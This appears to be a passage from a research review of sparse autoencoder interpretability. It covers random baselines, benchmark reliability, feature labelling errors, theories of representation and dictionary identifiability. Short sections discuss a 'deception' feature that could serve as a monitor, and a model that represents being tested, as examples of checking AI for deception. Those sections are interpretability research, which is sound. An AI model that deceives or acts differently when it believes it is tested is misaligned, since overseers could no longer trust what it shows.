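The trained and random models differed in a way that did not show up in the label scores. The difference was in each feature's entropy, which measures how widely its activity is spread over distinct tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. But high entropy does not guarantee that a feature is abstract,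 because the noise control had high entropy at every layer.

The paper's earlier title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title and the text make the narrower claim about metrics. Heap and colleagues deny that their result shows SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They also allow that an SAE might be describing a random network correctly, since passing on the sparse structure of the input is a simple form of computation. They cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the way a particular word is, so a random network has less sparse structure to pass on.

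### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes). Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were made. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true direction and the nearest learned one, which is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

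When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

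An SAE can score well with the wrong directions because its large dictionary gives it many to choose from. One random direction in 100 dimensions accounts on average for 1% of a vector's squared length. The best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12%, and the SAE may combine twenty directions.

When the features' frequencies were uneven, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. The frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With that spread, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. So an SAE can miss most of the features and still recover those that appear in a typical activation, though this is little help to someone looking for a rare feature.

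These tests assume that features occur independently, which is unrealistic, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated them on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with correlated features. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and its average best cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.64. For Matryoshka, the figures were 77% and 0.31. The other two types fell between these, in the same order on both measures. Reconstruction can therefore help rank SAEs trained on the same data, but no particular level of reconstruction guarantees that an SAE has recovered the true directions.

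### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning certain things. They built three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, while its encoder learns freely.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder vectors, so only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.
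- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts from random directions, and each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its encoder learns freely.

They trained all of these on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the probing test, a simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the strength of the single most relevant feature. In the editing test, the experimenters replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

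The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72), editing (0.73 against 0.72) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). But the Frozen Decoder scored the 0.69 in probing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored the 0.73 in editing. The abstract doesn't specify which baseline scored 0.87 in interpretability; the main text gives 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No baseline equalled the trained SAE on every test, and the best one at probing was the worst at editing.

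Saying that frozen variants "match" trained SAEs also overstates how close some of the results are. Across the three layers studied, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen variants in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

Probing scores and label scores depend on when features fire, and so on the encoder, which is still trained in the Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the stricter null model for these two tests, and it does worse. It scores 0.64 in probing, and only about 30% of its features have a label score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's label scores average 0.90. Even so, the Frozen Encoder does surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and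 the probing test picks out the best one.

The editing scores have a different problem, which is that an edit that changed nothing would still score about 0.5 on average, because it would fail completely on the first part of the score and succeed completely on the second. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet its editing score was 0.49, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. In these cases the baselines come close to the trained SAE mainly because the trained SAE hardly edits anything. Layer 12 is the only one of the three where the comparison is informative.

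### How random the soft-frozen directions are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the closest matches in both editing and label scores. If its directions were essentially random, these matches would be strong evidence against the argument from success.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the directions are too constrained to match real features. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary has 73,728 features. They calculate that the chance that even one starting point has a true direction within its permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly random directions efficiently, with "vanishingly small adjustments".

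But the calculation is about reaching a true direction exactly, and a direction can carry much of a feature without pointing straight at it. Let r be a random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The decoder may learn

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

This vector has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with u. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every true direction is nearly perpendicular to a given starting direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Every feature in the dictionary can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever direction training favours, which is about thirty times the typical value by chance. The rule lets each feature turn by up to 37 degrees, which is not a tiny angle. The remaining random component does limited harm because it is also nearly perpendicular to most of what the network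 represents.

This freedom seems to matter in Korznikov and colleagues' own measurements. With completely random directions, drawn the same way as the starting points of the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the SAE explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.56 in editing. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a component of only 0.31 along u, these figures rose to 69% and 0.68. At 0.8 they were 79% and 0.73. Most of the improvement in editing came with the first small departure from randomness, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder is better described as a constrained trained SAE than as a random one.

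The baseline is still useful because it shows that a score of 0.73 in editing does not require directions that closely match the network's variables. Most of its features would have failed the standard used in the artificial test, which counted a cosine above 0.8 as a good match. Korznikov and colleagues give another reason to take the baseline seriously. When an ordinary JumpReLU SAE was trained, its variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had barely moved. They suspect that much of an SAE's success comes from such small adjustments, but do not claim to have confirmed this. They describe their results as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs.

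### The reliability of the benchmarks

A baseline can also score nearly as well as a trained SAE because the test is too noisy or too insensitive to separate them. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and describes the audit as complementary to Korznikov and colleagues' work.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before one can trust the difference. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.016 for label scores, and 0.004 for the combined editing score. Korznikov and colleagues found a probing gap of 0.03 on the same layer of the same model, which would fall below the probing threshold if it came from single runs. They averaged over three training runs, so the comparison is rough,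 but a gap of this size is weak evidence either way.

He then followed SAEs through training. A sensible measure of quality should rise, or at least not fall, as an SAE learns, but scores on two tests fell when the tests ablated 500 features. The first, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance from data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most connected with it. The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether ablating a concept's features harms the classifier for that concept more than the classifiers for related concepts.

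The third check used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect one, built from the true features. On Spurious Correlation Removal, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 ablated features, scores on this metric had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the metric's usual setting. Probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features that the SAEs had room to learn. But when probes could use 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

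Chanin recommends abandoning the two failing tests. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5, but even that did not reliably separate variants of one SAE design. He could not check label scores and editing scores against known features because both require real language. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored closest to the trained SAE on these two tests.

### What follows from a failed null test

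*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation can go wrong into four kinds, and SAE research has examples of each.

- *Estimation error* is variation between seeds, data sets or settings, or a missing correction for multiple comparisons. The noise that Chanin measured belongs here.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a network used variables that no sparse sum of directions could capture, every SAE would have this fault.
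- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper treats this as the deepest problem, and it needs separate discussion.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim* occurs when researchers measure one thing and announce another. Heap and colleagues' label scores measure whether a description predicts when a feature fires. Someone who cites them as evidence of learned computation is making this mistake.

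As a remedy, the paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. It says researchers should state which behaviour they want to explain and on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They should report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and any rival explanations that fit equally well. They should also compare the result with suitable null models and say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

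The paper proposes a simple test that runs the same analysis on B null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. According to the paper, such tests take little compute for methods that need no retraining. But each random network produces new activations, so it needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on one graphics processor per SAE, so twenty would take about 240 hours.

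The null model also has to suit the claim being tested. One null model the paper suggests is a random rotation of the activations. This makes sense for claims about individual neurons, because rotation mixes them together, but it is useless for judging a dictionary. Rotating the encoder vectors and decoder directions along with the activations leaves every feature strength and reconstruction error unchanged, so a real network could never score better than this null model, however good its features were.

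If a suitable null model scores as well as the real system, the score is not evidence for anything the null model lacks. Heap and colleagues' random networks lack learned computation, so a high average label score is not evidence that an SAE found any. The score is still evidence that the labels predict when the features fire. The negative conclusion applies only to this score. Token entropy did distinguish trained networks from random ones, and a better test might too.

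The failure is much weaker evidence about the features themselves. One dictionary can score well because it found the network's variables, while another gets the same score because it had thousands of chances to find something that correlates with a concept. The tie removes the score as evidence for the first dictionary without adding evidence against it. The results on artificial data are stronger negative evidence, because three types of SAE missed most of the true features there. Whether the same happens in a language model depends on how closely its activations resemble the artificial ones.

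A feature may also be inherited from the input and still matter to the network. In one experiment in the dead-salmon paper, a linear formula was used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the layers above them were given random weights, as a null model, the last layer's activations accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the token embeddings, and only the improvement over the null model can be credited to the trained layers. But later layers can also use the inherited information. An Arabic-script feature, for example, might appear in a random network because the script is evident from the tokens, yet Bricken and colleagues found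 that ablating their Arabic-script feature made a trained model worse at predicting Arabic. A random network cannot serve as a null model for that result because it cannot predict Arabic even before ablation.

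## Whether a feature's label says what the feature represents

A high score is some evidence that a label predicts when its feature fires, even though labels can score as well on a random network as on a trained one. The strength of that evidence depends on the texts in the test. Even a label that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may be wrong about what the feature represents, because different properties of a text often occur together.

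### How automated labelling works

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and researchers now label SAE features in much the same way. A language model proposes a label from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, as GPT-4 did for Cunningham and colleagues. Then a model that is not given the feature's activations uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on other passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

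A label such as "legal terms" implies definite predictions about where the feature will activate in passages that nobody used to write the label. Checking those predictions is a real test of the label because some of them may be false.

But the procedure is circular in another way, because the label summarises the feature's activity and the test compares the label with more of that activity. The test doesn't measure what the network does with the feature.

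The test is also weaker if its passages closely resemble those used to write the label. If both sets of active passages come from the top of the feature's range, the test doesn't check whether the label fits weak activations, where Bricken and colleagues suspected that some features still mix several meanings. And if the same language model writes the label and makes the predictions, it may read a vague phrase the same way both times, even though a person would read it differently.

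### Rare features and balanced tests

Most features are silent on most tokens, which makes labels easy to overrate. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. Its label fits 90% of the tokens on which the feature fires and, wrongly, 10% of the rest. In a million tokens, the counts are:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| Label does not fit | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
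| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A balanced test might use 1,000 tokens that activate the feature and 1,000 that don't. If someone using the label classifies 900 of each group correctly, their accuracy is 90%, and 90% of the tokens they pick out activate the feature. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, 1,000 of which activate the feature, the same person would pick out 100,800 tokens, and only 900 of those, or 0.9%, would activate it. Their overall accuracy would still be 90%, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. Someone who always predicted that the feature was inactive would be 99.9% accurate.

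For even half of the tokens that fit a label to activate the feature, the label could fit no more than about 0.09% of the tokens on which the feature is silent. Testing a hundred randomly chosen silent tokens can't establish whether a label meets that standard, because a label at that limit would usually fit none of them. It is more efficient to look for tokens that fit the label and check whether the feature fires on them.

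Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for the GPT-2 labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the original test, the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also collected passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that should have activated them, and the labels covered only half of the text that did activate them. The labels still did far better than randomly assigned ones, which scored zero.

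Among these 300 neurons, a higher original score did not indicate a better label. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score well. The original test used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a proportion p of all passages contain it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For p = 0.001, that is about 0.5%, so the test would nearly always miss the mistake.

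Some labels are also too vague to test properly. One neuron was labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate it. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels.

### One label for many features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts had used only 235 labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, from 18 sites in the two models.

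McCann also measures the problem in bits. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, the same as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

The usual score cannot detect this because it depends only on the label and on where the feature fires, so two features that have the same label and fire on the same tokens must get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, the method finds others that fire on similar texts, then collects pairs of passages in which one passage activates only the first feature and the other activates only the second. A language model uses the first feature's label to pick the passage more likely to activate that feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.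 McCann has not yet tried this on machine-written labels, but expects them to fit more than one feature at least as often as human-written labels do.

The 82.1% figure may not hold for a whole dictionary, since many of the labels in this collection are about singular and plural. A shared label is also not always a fault. If a network passes the information that a noun is plural from layer to layer, the same label may be correct for features in several layers, and a reader can tell them apart by adding the layer to the label. More than half of the reused labels spanned several layers.

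A shared label is a bigger problem when two features in the same layer fire on different tokens, because the label cannot be exactly right for both. Short labels can leave out context. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features fired in algebra or scientific writing. The label is too broad for such a feature, and testing it on plural nouns from a cookbook would reveal the error.

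### Features that stay silent when they should fire

A feature and its label may disagree because the label is inaccurate, or because the feature responds unreliably to a concept that the label describes correctly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to isolate the second problem by leaving labels out of the test. They gave 15 passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

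They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A feature with a good label can therefore miss most of the texts it seems to be about, but by this measure only 6% of the well-labelled features missed half or more.

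The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. This is good evidence that the imitations were fair, but a feature might still reliably follow some property that both GPT-4.1-mini and the judges missed.

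One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours using only the algebra feature on an algebra text. The mathematics feature then does not activate, even though the text is about mathematics. Larger dictionaries have room for more specialised features, and average sensitivity fell with size, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

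These averages probably make the larger SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often enough to supply 15 passages and still fired when those passages were cut short. These requirements excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, including those that rarely fired.

### Coffee and coffins

Sensitivity measures whether a feature fires on texts like those that already activate it, but not what else it fires on. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for these other activations in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by the language model o4-mini.

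The researchers' first coffee feature, in layer 18, matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese, but not on "ristretto" or "crema". When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", and so on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Given a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead.

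"Coffee" is presumably much more common than "coffin" in the texts used to produce the label, so a language model could easily conclude that the feature represents the drink. A few randomly chosen passages on which the feature is inactive would not have corrected the mistake, because "coffin" is rare and the feature activates on it.

Ronge and colleagues found similar mistakes in other features. A feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on "exposure" in photography, and a "Morocco" feature fired on other words containing "mor". They picked these examples by hand and did not estimate how common such errors are. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have faults this easy to find. They also point out that a mismatch can occur because the feature combines several human concepts, the label is wrong, or steering failed.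 For "coff", the most likely cause is a wrong label, since the feature's activity and the steering result agree.

### What makes a state a representation

A feature that *represents* coffee does more than tend to fire when coffee comes up. Philosophers have often begun their accounts of representation with the idea of carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A representation, unlike information in this sense, can be false, as when a map shows a bridge that isn't there.

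*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input, and describes an experimental test for each.

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe, a classifier trained on the activations, can predict the property for inputs it has not seen.
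- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task. Removing the information, and leaving everything else as it was, should make the network do worse.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property. It should be possible for the network to process an input as though it had the property when it does not.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model had represented "waltzes" as a verb, that would explain the mistake. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

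Some philosophers would leave out the third of Harding's criteria, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the other two, information and use, but argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, so a test for representation need not include it. It also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the choice of a task, which a general account should avoid.

Asking which cases would count as misrepresentation helps to check a feature's label, even if the possibility of misrepresentation is not part of what representation *is*. The layer-29 feature's firing on "coffin" is an error if the feature represents coffee, but not if it represents the letters "coff". If it is an error, the network should treat the coffin to some extent as coffee. The steering result favours the view that the feature represents the letters, since changing "coffin" to "casket" changes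 the word but keeps the meaning.

Ronge and colleagues use a shorter list of conditions from Freiesleben. On their account, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if changing the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. As they state them, both conditions allow the part to activate on other things too, so the "coff" feature could meet both conditions for representing coffee.

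### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly are about fraud, lies and betrayal, and a language model labels the feature "deception". The label could refer to at least three properties, and four texts can distinguish them.

| Text | Mentions deception | A character deceives | The model deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate answer to a question about fraud law | yes | no | no |
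| A scene in which a swindler lies, with no word for lying | no | yes | no |
| The model's answer to a user, which it represents as false | no | no | yes |
| The model's answer to a user, false by honest mistake | no | no | no |

The first two properties often occur together in ordinary text, so the feature may carry information about both. A high label score does not distinguish between them, and it may provide no evidence about the third if the test passages include no deceptive answers by the model. The information criterion is therefore easy to meet and does not determine which property the label should name.

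Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state fires for dogs and also for blows to the head, a theory based on causes alone has trouble explaining why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

The use criterion narrows the choice, but the answer may depend on the task. The network might use the feature to predict what a swindler in a novel says next, but not to answer a user's question. Evidence from the novel would not justify an alarm that goes off whenever the feature fires while the network is answering a user.

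Harding's test for use also requires the experimenter to reduce the information about deception for every plausible way in which the later layers might read it. Switching off one feature isn't enough, because an SAE's encoder is only one way of reading an activation. If ablating the feature changes nothing, the network may still be getting the information from other features, or from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If ablation does change the output, the experimenter has to check that it didn't also disturb other properties, such as the tone of the text.

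To test whether a feature misrepresents something, researchers must first decide what it is supposed to represent. For example, a feature might fire while the model accurately summarises a fraud trial. This is a false alarm if the feature represents "the model is deceiving", but correct if it represents "the text mentions deception". If the feature represents the model's own deception, later layers should process the summary as though the model were lying. Researchers have not tested that interpretation if they cannot say what such processing would look like.

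Interpreting the feature as the model's own deception also presupposes that the model represents its answer as false, so the label needs evidence of something like belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets conditions for such evidence. They include accuracy, because beliefs should carry true information about the world, and use, because the model's behaviour should get worse as its beliefs become less accurate. Without such evidence, "texts about deception" is the safer label.

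### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description of an internal state can combine a claim about where the state occurs with a claim about what it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, while the second characterises it by giving it a role in producing the output. Šekrst and Geld argue that a test can support the first claim without supporting the second.

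Their target is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. An NLA replaces the SAE's dictionary with English. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the second activation close to the first.

The reward depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the original, so a description can score well just by identifying the right activation. If "sorry" and "unfortunately" are enough to identify it, deleting the claim about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

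The method's developers removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false claims did more damage when they were related to the input text than when they were not. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the text rather than truth itself, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input, so the experiment did not directly test any claim about what a state does.

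One objection is that characterising words sometimes matter. When the developers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and steered the model with the resulting difference between activations, the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the developers had to steer the model to find out what this activation does. The reply is convincing about the score, which would have been the same if steering had had no effect.

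They acknowledge that the developers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods, but worry that such checks are hardest where people most want to use the method. For instance, an NLA may generate a statement that the model believes someone is testing it. Experiments show that some state of the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might reflect only that test prompts look artificial.

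Part of this argument also applies to SAEs, because a label can accurately describe when a feature fires and still be wrong about what the feature does. The usual label score compares the label only with the feature's activity, so it doesn't test whether the label is right about what the feature does. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score could not distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

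The premise about reconstruction does not carry over to SAE labels, because they play no part in reconstruction. Shuffling the labels among the features would leave the reconstruction error unchanged, so good reconstruction is no evidence for a label, even as a way of identifying the feature. An NLA's description has to contain enough information to recover a particular activation, whereas the label "plural nouns" does not identify which of McCann's 101 features it belongs to.

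SAE labels do have two advantages over NLA descriptions. First, the standard procedure doesn't train the labelling model on reconstruction, so the model gets no reward for developing a private code. NLA training could in principle reward such a code, and the developers use a penalty to keep the descriptions in readable English. Second, each SAE label belongs to one known direction, which researchers can ablate or steer. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation produced which part of the description.

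Šekrst and Geld recommend putting claims that identify a feature and claims that characterise it in separate fields, and marking the characterising claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. SAE dictionaries could do the same. The entry for the "coff" feature would then record that it fires on the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee", and would separately record that suppressing it once made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

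## Whether there is one correct set of features

The "coff" feature belongs to a dictionary learned in one training run. Even if its label is exactly right, a second SAE trained on the same layer could lack the feature and divide the same activations differently. Anyone who explains a model's answer by naming features therefore needs a reason to prefer the dictionary that contains them.

Statisticians would ask whether the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and stated assumptions narrow it to a known set of equivalent answers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this set as the hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart, given how they have interacted with the model. Some differences between dictionaries are harmless, such as renumbering the features or doubling the length of a direction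 while halving its strengths. If all the dictionaries that fit equally well differ only in these ways, the dictionary is identifiable. Joshi and colleagues classify the usual evidence for SAEs as support for *a* sparse description of the activations, which does not establish that the description is unique.

### When the data fix the dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that only one dictionary fits the data under some conditions. It assumes that every activation in a network is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a list of M directions of length 1, with no negative weights. If the directions are well separated and the data are rich, the activations determine both the directions and their weights, apart from how the directions are numbered.

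The directions are well separated if no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. If A is the matrix of directions and v is any list of amounts, positive or negative, with at most 2K non-zero entries, then for some fixed γ > 0

‖Av‖ ≥ γ·‖v‖

The number 2K comes from comparing two descriptions of the same activation. If u and u′ each use at most K features and Au = Au′, then A(u − u′) = 0. Since u − u′ has at most 2K non-zero entries, it must be zero under the condition, so the two descriptions are the same. The three directions at 120 degrees satisfy the condition for K = 1 because no two of them cancel, so 2·d₂ is the only permitted description of its activation. They fail the condition for K = 3 because all three sum to zero, which makes d₁ + 3·d₂ + d₃ an equally valid description of the same activation.

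This makes the strengths unique once the directions are known. For the directions to be unique too, the data must be rich, meaning that every combination of K features occurs in sufficiently varied strengths. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. This person needs only one word, "sidewalktree". But someone who also has to describe a tree standing alone would need "sidewalktree" and a second word to remove the sidewalk, and would do better with "tree" and "sidewalk".

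Earlier theorems had ruled out rival dictionaries with the same number of directions (M) and the same number of features active at a time (K). Peng and colleagues also rule out some with different values. They show that no other well-separated dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer features active at a time, and that one with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once as the original.

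Language models may violate every one of these conditions. Their activations may not be exact sparse sums, since the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The directions may also overlap too much, and Barez and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable because a language model's features are correlated. The richness condition is even harder to meet. 100,000 features with 50 active at a time have more than 10¹⁸⁵ combinations, and many are impossible, such as any that contains "dog" but not "animal".

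Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would apply to the best possible dictionary, which training might not find. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. But the proof relies on separate assumptions that the features are identifiable and that training approaches the optimum, and more data doesn't guarantee either.

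### How "animal" stops firing on dogs

In the case of dogs and animals, let a be the direction for "animal" and g a perpendicular direction for "dog", both of length 1. A cat produces the activation a, and a dog produces a + g.

An SAE with room for two features could learn a and g. On a dog, each would have a strength of 1, so the reconstruction would be perfect and the total strength, which the usual penalty charges for, would be 2. The SAE could instead learn a and the merged direction m = (a + g)/√2, which also has length 1. Now

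a + g = √2·m

so a dog costs √2, or about 1.41. A cat costs 1 with either dictionary. Both dictionaries have two features and reconstruct everything perfectly, so the loss favours the merged one. No dictionary could describe dogs more cheaply, because unit directions whose strengths add up to less than √2 cannot build a vector of length √2. An SAE that limits the number of active features has the same preference, since the merged dictionary uses one feature where the other uses two.

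The feature with direction a now fires on cats and horses but not on dogs. This is feature absorption, one cause of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured. Absorption can also be partial. If the network represents a particular dog as a + 0.6·g, the description with the lowest total strength is 0.4·a + 0.85·m, which totals 1.25 instead of 1.6. The "animal" feature then fires at less than half its proper strength.

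Merging works here only because every dog is an animal. If some inputs contained g without a, the merged dictionary would have to write g as √2·m − a, which is impossible because strengths cannot be negative. Even an SAE that minimised its loss perfectly would still absorb the animal feature.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues looked for this in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They studied features for the first letter of a word, because anyone can check whether such a feature is right. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short" while a feature for that word does. One can detect such cases by training a probe for the letter and looking for words where the probe responds strongly, the letter feature does not, and some other active feature points partly along the probe's direction.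 Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption.

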